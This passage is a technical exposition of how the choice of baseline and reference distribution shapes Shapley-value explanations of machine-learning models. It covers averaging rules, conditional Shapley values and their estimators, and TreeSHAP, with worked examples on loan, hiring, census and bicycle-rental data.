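The usual quality check hardly reflects this difference. Stiller and colleagues measure faithfulness by drawing 10,000 random coalitions and testing how well the attributions of the cells in each one add up to the change in the model's output, with 1 as a perfect score. *OperatorSHAP*'s explainer, a second network trained to produce the attributions, scored 0.950 with zeros and 0.985 with averages for Darcy flow. For the spreading substance, it scored 0.994 with zeros and 0.915 with averages. The researchers conclude that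 the choice of baseline does not meaningfully influence faithfulness, yet they describe the differences between the two Darcy maps as "grave".

Both findings can hold because the check compares each set of attributions with coalition values based on the same reference that was used to compute them. In the linear loan example, (20, 12) and (−10, −4) would each score a perfect 1, even though the applicant's income has a positive attribution in the first set and a negative one in the second.

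*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) introduces a method for estimating Shapley values on graphs and describes its estimates as robust to the choice of baseline. Their average cosine similarity to the exact values, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.997 with a mean baseline and 0.976 with a zero baseline. Each estimate was compared with exact values for the same baseline, so these results show that the method can estimate Shapley values with either baseline, not that the two baselines give similar values.

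Stiller and colleagues advise researchers to report the baseline with the attributions, and to use a mean as the baseline where zero is not a valid value, as with permeability or density.

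## Averages over many reference points: uniform, product and data distributions

An explanation based on one reference point may reflect a peculiarity of that point. A common remedy is to average over many references, as the uniform, product and data rules did in the hiring example. These rules differ only in how they weight each possible reference. Merrick and Taly prove that the resulting Shapley value is the weighted average of the Shapley values computed with each reference as the baseline.

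### Averaging the games or averaging the explanations

Let R be a complete reference drawn from the reference distribution. With R as a single reference point, the value function is

$$v_R(S) = f(x_S,\ R_{\bar S})$$

and all three rules set v(S) to the expected value of v_R(S). Write w_S for the weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! in the subset form of the Shapley value. Then

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S} w_S\left(\mathbb{E}[v_R(S\cup\{i\})] - \mathbb{E}[v_R(S)]\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{S} w_S\left(v_R(S\cup\{i\}) - v_R(S)\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(v_R)]$$

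The second step moves the expectation outside the sum, which is valid because the weights w_S are the same for every R and R has the same distribution for every coalition. For a dataset of n equally weighted rows, the result follows from applying the linearity axiom to n games, each multiplied by 1/n.

A program can therefore average the model's outputs over the references and then compute one set of Shapley values, or compute a set for each reference and then average the sets. Both methods give the same result, but the second keeps the values for each reference. Merrick and Taly use the spread of those values to put confidence intervals on the average.

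The hiring example provides a check. For the male-lifter model and the hired man who lifts well, the single-reference values and the weights are:

| Reference (male, good lifter) | Value for male | Value for lifting | Uniform weight | Product weight | Data weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
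| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

With the data weights, "male" gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. The uniform weights give 0.375 to each feature, and the product weights give 0.075 to "male" and 0.475 to lifting. These match the values calculated earlier from the coalitions.

The table also shows why the value for sex is small. Half of the pool are men who lift well, and comparing the hired man with them contributes nothing. Another 40% are men who cannot lift, so comparing him with them credits only lifting. Under the data rule, sex gets credit only from comparisons with women, who make up 10% of the pool. The product rule adds women who lift well, and comparisons with them account for two-thirds of the 0.075 it assigns to sex.

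The conditional rule does not belong to this family, because the distribution it draws from changes with the coalition. No choice of weights could reproduce its result for the men-only model. Lifting gets zero against all four references there, so every weighted average is also zero, but the conditional value was 0.05.

### What dummy and interchangeable features receive

Suppose feature i is a dummy feature and r is any reference. The hybrid inputs for S and S ∪ {i} differ only in feature i, so the model returns the same output for both. Feature i therefore adds nothing to any coalition, and its Shapley value against r is zero. Averaging these zeros over any reference distribution also gives zero, even if the distribution is very unlike the data. Merrick and Taly call this property insensitivity.

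An auditor who computes exact values under any of these rules can therefore treat a nonzero value for sex as proof that the model uses sex. A zero does not prove that the model ignores sex, because the feature may match every reference, or its positive and negative values may cancel in the average.

Averaging protects symmetry less well. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that two interchangeable features are sure to get equal credit only if the reference distribution is also symmetric in them. In the table above, the references (0, 0) and (1, 1) treat the two features alike, so the value for "male" minus the value for lifting equals the weight of (0, 1) minus the weight of (1, 0). This difference is zero under the uniform rule. It is −0.4 under both the data rule (0 − 0.4) and the product rule (0.05 − 0.45), because men who cannot lift outnumber women who can.

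### Real rows and independent draws

Unlike the data rule, the product rule discards the correlations between features. Sundararajan and Najmi show with a two-feature model, f = x₁x₂, that this changes the average prediction. In their data, half of the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the average prediction is 0.5. The product rule keeps each feature's frequencies but treats the features as independent, which gives all four pairs probability 0.25. Only (1, 1) produces a 1, so the average prediction falls to 0.25.

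The model outputs 1 for the explained input (1, 1). This is 0.5 above the average output under the data distribution and 0.75 above it under the product distribution. The two features split the difference equally, so each gets 0.25 under the data distribution and 0.375 under the product distribution. The increase comes from the references (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

Averaging over the data distribution still creates hybrid inputs, which combine some feature values from the input being explained with others from a reference point. But each reference point is a real row in the dataset, so a user can look it up.

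### When the mean can stand in for an average

A user might hope to save time by replacing a thousand references with their mean. For a linear model this works. Feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) against one reference, and averaging over references gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i(x_i - R_i)] = w_i\left(x_i - \mathbb{E}[R_i]\right)$$

which is the baseline Shapley value for the mean. Sundararajan and Najmi state the result for independent features, where the conditional Shapley values agree as well. The step shown here needs no independence.

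In the original loan example, the score was 0.5 × income + 4 × years employed, and the applicant had an income of 40 and 3 years of employment. Suppose there are two reference applicants, (20, 10) and (60, 6), whose mean is (40, 8). Income's Shapley value is +10 against the first and −10 against the second, and employment's is −28 and −12. The averages are 0 for income and −20 for employment, the same as the values against the mean.

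An interaction breaks the match when the features are correlated. With a term w₁₂x₁x₂ in the model, each of the two features' values contains −w₁₂r₁r₂/2. The average of r₁r₂ exceeds the product of the two means by their covariance, which measures how the features vary together. The data rule therefore gives each of these features

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w_{12}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_1, R_2)$$

less than the mean reference does. For x₁x₂ in Sundararajan and Najmi's data, the covariance is 0.25. The mean reference (0.5, 0.5) gives each feature 0.375, and subtracting 0.125 gives the data rule's 0.25.

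The mean reference and the product rule agree here because the model x₁x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. For such models, the average output over independent draws equals the output at the mean. The male-lifter model has the same form if it is extended to fractions as male × lifter. Its mean applicant (0.9, 0.5) then gives the same values as the product rule, 0.075 and 0.475.

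Even this agreement fails when a model has thresholds or curves. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50, and the two references earn 20 and 80. For an applicant who earns 60, income gets a value of 1 against the first reference and 0 against the second, which averages to 0.5. The mean reference earns 50 and is also approved, so income gets 0 against it. Tree-based models consist entirely of thresholds, so their users cannot count on the mean reference to give the same values as averaging over the references.

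### Uniform references on census data

Merrick and Taly tested the three reference distributions on the Adult Income dataset. Their model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They chose a well-educated person who scored only about 0.06.

| Reference distribution | Average prediction | Relationship | Capital gain | Education | Marital status | Age |
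|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Product | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.82 | 0.01 | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Under the uniform distribution, capital gain accounts for nearly all of the explanation, even though this person's capital gain is zero, as it is for over 90% of the dataset. A uniform draw from a continuous range is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every reference has a capital gain, and the person looks unusual only in comparison with these references. The model gives high scores to people with large gains, which is why the average prediction rises to 0.82.

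The −0.79 still correctly describes the model. To see what made up the data average, Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the attributions they produced. In one group, with 4.4% of the references, the average prediction was 0.99 and capital gain had an average attribution of −0.70. Multiplying −0.70 by 0.044 gives −0.03, so this small group produces almost all of the data rule's figure. Both rules' figures reflect the effect of a large capital gain, but such gains are common among the uniform rule's references and rare among the data rule's.

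The value −0.03 better explains why this person scores lower than other people in the data, because having no capital gain hardly distinguishes anybody. But this value is a poor basis for judging whether the model can react strongly to capital gains, and an analyst who saw only the data average could easily miss that it does.

Drawing references from the data distribution also dilutes the other attributions. More than half of the references (55.3%) had an average prediction of 0.04, close to this person's own score, and no feature had an average attribution larger than 0.02 in size against them. Merrick and Taly regard these references as irrelevant to why the score is low.

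### The case for equal weights

The uniform rule does not depend on who happens to be in the sample, an advantage that is not apparent in the census example. The hired man's values would stay at 0.375 each no matter who applied, and the comparison would always include a woman who lifts well. These are good reasons to give all possible inputs equal weight when examining how a model treats them.

The advantage is greatest for yes/no features. For a number such as capital gain, the modeller has to choose a range, and if it runs from the smallest to the largest value in the data, one very rich person can determine the upper limit. The uniform distribution also depends on the scale, so it is not free of assumptions for such features. On a range from $1 to $100,000, half of the uniform draws exceed about $50,000. If the modeller records the logarithm of the amount instead, half exceed only about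 $316.

### A critique that assumes uniform inputs

In a series of papers, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé argue that Shapley explanations can mislead. The first, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* by Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), assumes uniformly distributed inputs, which gives all references equal weight, and the later papers keep that assumption. They define the value function by a conditional expectation, but for independent features this equals the ordinary average over references, so the averaging result applies to their examples.

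They define importance using logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the explained input guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no superfluous members, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature may still change the model's output for other inputs, so it is not necessarily a dummy feature.

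Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, illustrate the problem with a small regression tree. It returns 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1. If feature 1 equals 0, it returns −0.5 or 1.5, depending on feature 2. The explained input is (1, 1). Fixing feature 1 guarantees the output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. Under uniform inputs, however, the Shapley values are 0 and 0.25. Splitting the average by reference shows why:

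| Reference | Model output | Value for feature 1 | Value for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Let p be the weight of (0, 0) and q the weight of (0, 1). Feature 1 then gets (p − q)/2 and feature 2 gets p. Feature 1 gets zero only when p = q, which would not hold in most real datasets. Feature 2 gets credit as long as (0, 0) occurs at all, and its value is larger in absolute terms than feature 1's unless (0, 1) is at least three times as common as (0, 0). The same threshold applies to the whole family of such models in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), where a parameter can make the misplaced credit arbitrarily large.

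The yes/no models in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) follow a similar pattern. One model returns x₁ if x₃ = 0 and x₂ if x₃ = 1. For the explained input (1, 1, 1), feature 3 is relevant, but its average Shapley value is zero. Its value is +0.5 against the reference (0, 1, 0), −0.5 against (1, 0, 0), and zero against every other reference, so the average is zero only if the first two references are equally common.

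Another example depends far less on the choice of reference distribution. This model returns 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features equal 1. It returns 0 for the explained input (1, 1, 1, 1), and feature 4 is irrelevant because setting it to 0 would keep the output at 0 whatever the other features were. Under uniform inputs, feature 4 gets 0.17, while the relevant features get about −0.12 each. A single all-zero reference produces the same ordering, with 0.25 for feature 4 and −0.083 for each of the others. The example fails if every reference has x₄ = 1, because feature 4 then always matches the explained input.

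Changing the reference distribution therefore addresses only part of the critique, because the rest is a disagreement about what an explanation should measure. In the regression tree, feature 2 can move the output from −0.5 to 1.5 when feature 1 is 0, and its Shapley value includes credit for that. A reader might reasonably conclude that changing feature 2 would change this prediction, but it would not. The Shapley value accurately describes the comparison with the references, but it does not identify which features guarantee the prediction.

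Huang and his co-authors blame the value function rather than the Shapley formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, they also construct a case where a single reference point gives the only relevant feature a score of zero. One of their proposed replacements sets v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. For the regression tree, this gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0.

Checking every possible input is impractical for a large model, so Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, check sufficiency only on a sample of rows. They acknowledge that the result may differ from the one for the full model. In the hiring example, when all four kinds of applicant are checked, both features are needed for sufficiency in the male-lifter model, and each gets 0.5. In the actual pool, every good lifter is a man and gets hired, so lifting alone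 counts as sufficient and gets 1, while sex gets 0. For the men-only model, either feature is sufficient by itself in the same pool, so lifting gets 0.5 although the model doesn't use it. Even when a logical test replaces the average, the user still has to choose which inputs to include.

### Large effects that average to zero

The cancellation in the small models also occurs with real data. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained its prediction of 210 for 9 p.m. on a day in May. These are the average attributions:

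| Reference distribution | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 151 | 3 | 47 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Product | 141 | 6 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Uniform | 128 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

All three rows suggest that temperature matters most and that the hour barely matters. But when Merrick and Taly looked at the comparisons with individual rows of the data, hour had the largest attribution in absolute terms in more than 60% of them. Grouping the references by their attributions shows what the average conceals:

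| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |

The first group probably consists largely of night hours, when few people cycle, and the last group largely of busy commuting hours. A time of 9 p.m. raises the prediction by 140 rentals compared with the first group and lowers it by 247 compared with the last. These positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the average value for hour, weighted by the size of the five groups, is between 2 and 3. Temperature has a positive value in every group, and its average is 47.

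Merrick and Taly picked the person in the census example partly for a high level of education, yet education's average Shapley value was −0.01. It was +0.08 against 28% of the references and −0.47 against a group of 2.1%. Reporting only the near-zero average would suggest that the model did not use education for this person.

The spread of the single-reference values can reveal this kind of cancellation. A dummy feature gets zero against every reference, so its values have no spread, whereas the values for hour range over hundreds of rentals. Merrick and Taly advise users to plot the single-reference values, or at least check their variance and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values), before relying on the mean.

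Another option is to drop the signs before averaging. With the five group averages, this gives about 95 rentals for hour and 47 for temperature, which reverses their order, but the values no longer add up to 59, the gap between this prediction and the average.

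## The conditional distribution and the tree shortcut

Unlike the uniform, product and data rules, the conditional rule compares the explained input with a different group for each coalition, namely the people who share its values on the present features. A present feature can therefore change v(S) through its effect on the model's output and through the information it carries about the absent features. A feature that the model ignores still receives credit if it carries such information.

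Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model f = y², which ignores its other input, x. Nearly all rows in the data are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a tiny fraction are (5, 5). The input being explained is (5, 5), for which the model returns 25. The average output is about 2.5, which leaves about 22.5 to divide between x and y.

| Rule | v(none) | v(x) | v(y) | v(both) | Value for x | Value for y |
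|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Under the data rule, setting x = 5 in a random row leaves y at 1 or 2, so the average output stays at 2.5. Under the conditional rule, x = 5 selects only the (5, 5) rows. Knowing x then determines the output as completely as knowing y does, so the two features split the 22.5 equally. The split would be the same even if (5, 5) occurred once in a million rows.

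The effect also appears in health data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index to the features being explained, although the model does not use it. Body mass index received conditional credit, and the other features' values shrank. Conditional values therefore depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even if the model does not use them.

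### The argument for conditioning

Researchers who accept this behavior usually do so because they distrust the alternative. Their argument has four premises:

1. The marginal rule runs the model on hybrid inputs.
2. When features depend on one another, many hybrids could never occur.
3. Nobody trained or tested the model on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.
4. An explanation of a real prediction should not rest on arbitrary outputs.

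Conditioning avoids the problem because it averages only over inputs that can occur together with the present values. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the hybrids by keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling in the rest from other digits, which produces broken strokes that no one would write. Hybrids of tabular data can be just as unrealistic. Their abalone dataset records four weights and three lengths for each shellfish, and combining one animal's length with another's weight can describe an animal that could not exist.

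Training penalizes a model's errors only on the rows it receives, so two models can agree on every realistic input and still disagree on hybrids. Frye and colleagues used this to hide a model's dependence on sex. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex averaged zero over the dataset. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

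Such a change is possible because other features can stand in for sex. A relationship status of "husband" or "wife", for example, reveals it almost perfectly. The zero correctly reflects that changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, but it would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the new network treats men and women differently.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating correlated features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. A simulation set-up from Chen, Janizek and colleagues makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). The marginal Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3.

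Suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, while x₁ is independent of both. Learning that x₂ = 1 then raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, so x₂ alone is worth 2 + 3ρ. Similarly, x₃ alone is worth 3 + 2ρ. Averaging over the orders of arrival gives

$$\phi_1 = 1,\qquad \phi_2 = 2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3 = 3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

At ρ = 0.9, the second and third features get 2.45 and 2.55. Correlation makes these values nearly equal, although the model gives the features weights of 2 and 3.

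Whether 2 and 3 are wrong depends on the definition. Aas and colleagues extend Kernel SHAP to dependent features and measure its accuracy by how far its estimates are from the conditional values, which they call the true Shapley values. By that measure, the marginal values are inaccurate whenever they differ from the conditional ones, but someone who wanted to recover the model's weights would consider them exact.

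Frye and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which the right answer was known independently. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for spotting unusual points, identified every outlier. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give its five largest values to those five features. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

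The forest was right to flag the hybrids, since combining the features of a "0" point and a "1" point produces an unusual record. The problem was using such records to represent normal points. The experiment therefore supports the second premise more than the third, because it shows that impossible references can spoil a comparison even when the model's outputs for them are reasonable. Outlier detection is also an especially hard case for the marginal rule, because the model's task is to react to unusual combinations.

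### Absence as an intervention

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional rule because it does not measure how an algorithm's inputs cause its output, which they think an explanation should describe. To make this causal relationship precise, they distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but a user can enter any value without changing the person.

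Suppose wealth tends to raise both a person's income and their credit limit. Observing a high income is then a reason to expect a high limit. Typing a higher income into the bank's software leaves the entry for the limit as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first case conditions on X_S = x_S and the second is an intervention, written do(X_S = x_S). The intervention fixes the entries in S and leaves the others with their usual joint distribution:

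$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here Y is the algorithm's output. The right-hand side is the data rule, so on this view that rule is the correct definition and does not assume that the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues also object that conditioning can credit a feature the model doesn't use. They think Lundberg and Lee's approximation, the data rule, was already correct, and they cite the method of Aas and colleagues as an attempt to improve SHAP that makes it worse.

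This reply deals well with the objection that hybrids are impossible. A hybrid is a record submitted to a program, so the person it describes doesn't have to exist. In the hiring example, submitting a record of a woman who lifts well was the best way to find out whether the company's model used sex, even though no such woman had applied.

The objection about untested outputs is harder to dismiss. A program's output for an impossible record is a fact about the program, but it may be poor evidence of how the program treats real people, and a developer can manipulate it, as the census experiment showed. The causal claim also applies only to the program. A marginal value for income describes the effect of changing that one entry, not what would happen if an applicant earned more, because a raise would probably change other entries too.

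Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, argue that every rule has at least one of two problems. Running the model outside the data can produce different explanations for two models that agree on all real inputs, while staying within the data can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give the same output for every row in the data, so a rule that uses only the data and the models' outputs on it must give both models the same attributions. If the rule also gave zero to every feature a model does not use, x₂ would get zero because f does not use it, and x₁ would get zero because g does not use it, leaving nothing to account for the output. Hiabu and colleagues respond by reporting the separate effects of features and of their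 interactions, so users do not have to rely on one number per feature.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on whether the user wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They tested the first aim on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, by setting each applicant's top-ranked features to the average one at a time. The model's predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal values. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean. For the second aim, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes that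 the model had left out. When they instead fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values recovered more of the true genes than they had with the sparse model. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle which values to use for an auditor, who may care about one particular model and also about how it treats the people who actually apply.

### Matching on continuous data

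Choosing to condition still leaves more than one possible answer. In the hiring pool, which has two yes/no features, hundreds of people might match the explained input on the present features, but with incomes recorded to the dollar, the explained person might be the only match.

Sundararajan and Najmi work out what happens if every value in the explained row is unique. Any coalition with at least one feature then selects only that row, and its value is f(x). Whichever feature arrives first receives the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction, and later features add nothing. Each of the d features comes first equally often, so

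$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{d}\quad\text{for every } i$$

The model's weights have no effect on this split, so a feature the model doesn't use gets as large a share as any other. If the person being explained is not in the dataset, no row matches and the averages are undefined.

In the original loan example, an applicant with an income of 40 and 3 years of employment scored 32 against an average of 52. The marginal values were 0 for income and −20 for employment. If no other applicant has exactly this income or length of employment, exact matching gives each feature −10. A lender would then cite low income as a reason for declining somebody whose income is average.

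A natural remedy is to accept near matches, but the user then has to decide how near. Suppose a slightly wider window for income admits one more person, who earns 42, has been employed for 12 years and scores 69. The value of income alone becomes (32 + 69)/2 = 50.5. If nobody else is a near match on employment, the Shapley values change to −0.75 for income and −19.25 for employment, so one extra row has removed nearly all of income's share.

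Sundararajan and Najmi found the same sensitivity in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. Adding just enough random noise to make every feature value unique would have made all ten attributions identical. They also tried counting two patients as a match if they differed by less than a set fraction of a standard deviation on each present feature. Fractions of 0.1 and 0.2 gave visibly different attributions, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose between the two fractions.

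### Estimators of the conditional average

Other methods replace matching with a statistical model of how the features relate. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, sort the available methods into six classes:

| Class | How it estimates v(S) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Draws absent values from random rows | Gives marginal values, which are biased estimates of conditional ones if features are dependent |
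| Empirical | Gives more weight to rows near the explained input | Few rows are near on many features |
| Parametric | Assumes a known type of distribution, such as a normal one | The assumption may be wrong |
| Generative | Trains a flexible model to produce the absent values | Training and sampling can take hours |
| Separate regression | Trains one model per coalition to predict f(x) from the present features | The number of models doubles with each feature |
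| Surrogate regression | Trains one model for all coalitions | One model must learn every pattern of absence |

The regression methods work because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. A model that predicts f(x) well from income alone therefore estimates v(income). This regression learns to reproduce the outputs of the fixed model being explained, whereas the older method retrains on the actual outcomes.

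Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method when the user knows the type of distribution almost exactly. Otherwise, they favor a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained, such as a forest to explain a forest. Regression usually takes longer to train than methods that sample absent values, but it explains new cases faster.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid the repeated training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts new rows immediately. To estimate a coalition's value, they give it only the columns in that coalition, with the outputs of the model being explained as the target.

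On real data, nobody knows the true conditional Shapley values. Olsen and Christensen therefore score each method by the squared difference between f(x) and its estimate of v(S), averaged over coalitions and test cases. The true conditional average would minimize this score, although not to zero, because the present features rarely determine the output. Lower scores are better:

| Dataset (number of features) | Independence | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version, separate regressions |
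|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features (7) | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features (8) | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult income (14) | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The abalone rows show how much the definition can matter. The continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89, and the marginal coalition values are far from the conditional ones. This gap doesn't show that the marginal calculation failed, because it was estimating a different quantity.

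TabPFN did best on the first three rows, where the explained models were smooth. On the full abalone data, it took about 4 minutes, while the best earlier method took roughly 12 hours on different hardware. The other two models consisted of trees, and tree-based regressions estimated their conditional averages better. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only slightly worse there. That fits the income data, but on the wine data TabPFN's score was nearly double the best forest's.

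They also tried a faster variant that gives TabPFN the complete table once and then marks each case's absent features as missing. On the seven-feature abalone data, it scored 5.07 with one version of the network, compared with 1.14 for separate regressions. Accepting missing values, whether in a network or through a tree's code for "missing", does not necessarily mean averaging over them correctly.

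### Following a decision tree

Credit, fraud and insurance models often consist of hundreds of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a much faster method for these models, based on conditional expectations. The original version, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background dataset because it uses the number of training rows that passed through each branch when the tree was grown.

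To find v(S) for one tree, the algorithm starts at the root, the first split, and works down:

1. If the split tests a present feature, it follows the branch that the explained input takes.
2. If the split tests an absent feature, it follows both branches. It weights each one by the share of training rows at that split that went that way.
3. At each leaf it reaches, it multiplies the leaf's prediction by the weights collected along the path. The sum over leaves is v(S).

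*QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute these values, writes the rule as a sum of products over leaves. In a slightly expanded form, it is

$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell}\nu_\ell\prod_{\substack{e\in E_\ell\\ j(e)\in S}}\mathbf{1}[x\text{ takes }e]\ \prod_{\substack{e\in E_\ell\\ j(e)\notin S}}p_e$$

where ν is the prediction at leaf ℓ, E is the set of branches leading to it, j(e) is the feature tested at branch e, and p is the share of rows that took that branch. For a model with many trees, the algorithm adds up the results.

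The shares in step 2 come only from rows that reached the split, and those rows have already passed the tests above it. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore conditions on features higher up in the tree but not on features lower down.

Take a model that returns 1 if two yes/no features both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The explained input is (1, 1), and the training data have these frequencies:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
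|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A tree can represent this model by testing x₁ first and then, if x₁ = 1, testing x₂. If only x₁ is present, the algorithm follows the branch for x₁ = 1, where x₂ = 1 in 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the rows, so v(1) = 0.6, the conditional average. If only x₂ is present, the root tests an absent feature, so the algorithm follows both branches with a weight of 0.5 each. The branch for x₁ = 0 leads to a prediction of 0 and the other to a prediction of 1. This gives v(2) = 0.5, the marginal average. The true conditional average is 0.75, because three-quarters of the rows with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1.

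Another tree can test x₂ first and give the same predictions. For that tree, v(2) is the conditional average, 0.75, and v(1) is the marginal average, 0.4.

| Rule | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (marginal) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.425 |
| TreeSHAP, x₁ tested first | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
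| TreeSHAP, x₂ tested first | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.175 | 0.525 |

x₂ matters more than x₁ under both the marginal and conditional rules. The tree that tests x₁ first reverses this order. The tree that tests x₂ first keeps it but widens the gap between the features to 0.35, compared with 0.10 under the marginal rule and 0.15 under the conditional rule.

In this example, the feature at the root gains credit because the two features are positively correlated, and it would lose credit if the correlation were negative. If the features were independent, all four rows would be the same.

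Sundararajan and Najmi asked Scott Lundberg which distribution the method assumes. He replied that it was "the distribution generated by the tree". The example shows that each tree implies its own reference distribution, so the model has no single one.

### Same predictions, different explanations

In the example above, a training algorithm that picks the split with the lowest remaining variance would test x₂ first, so it would grow only one of the two trees. However, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, give a pair of trees that are almost equally likely to result from training. Both divide a square into the same three regions and make the same predictions. After the first split, the remaining variance is about 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other, so a slightly different sample could change which one the algorithm grows.

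For the 27% of the data in one of the regions, TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders. Working through the published parameters gives these values:

| Method | Value for feature 1 | Value for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, feature 2 tested first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| TreeSHAP, feature 1 tested first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

If these were credit models, the bank's leading reason for declining an applicant could change after retraining even though no prediction had changed.

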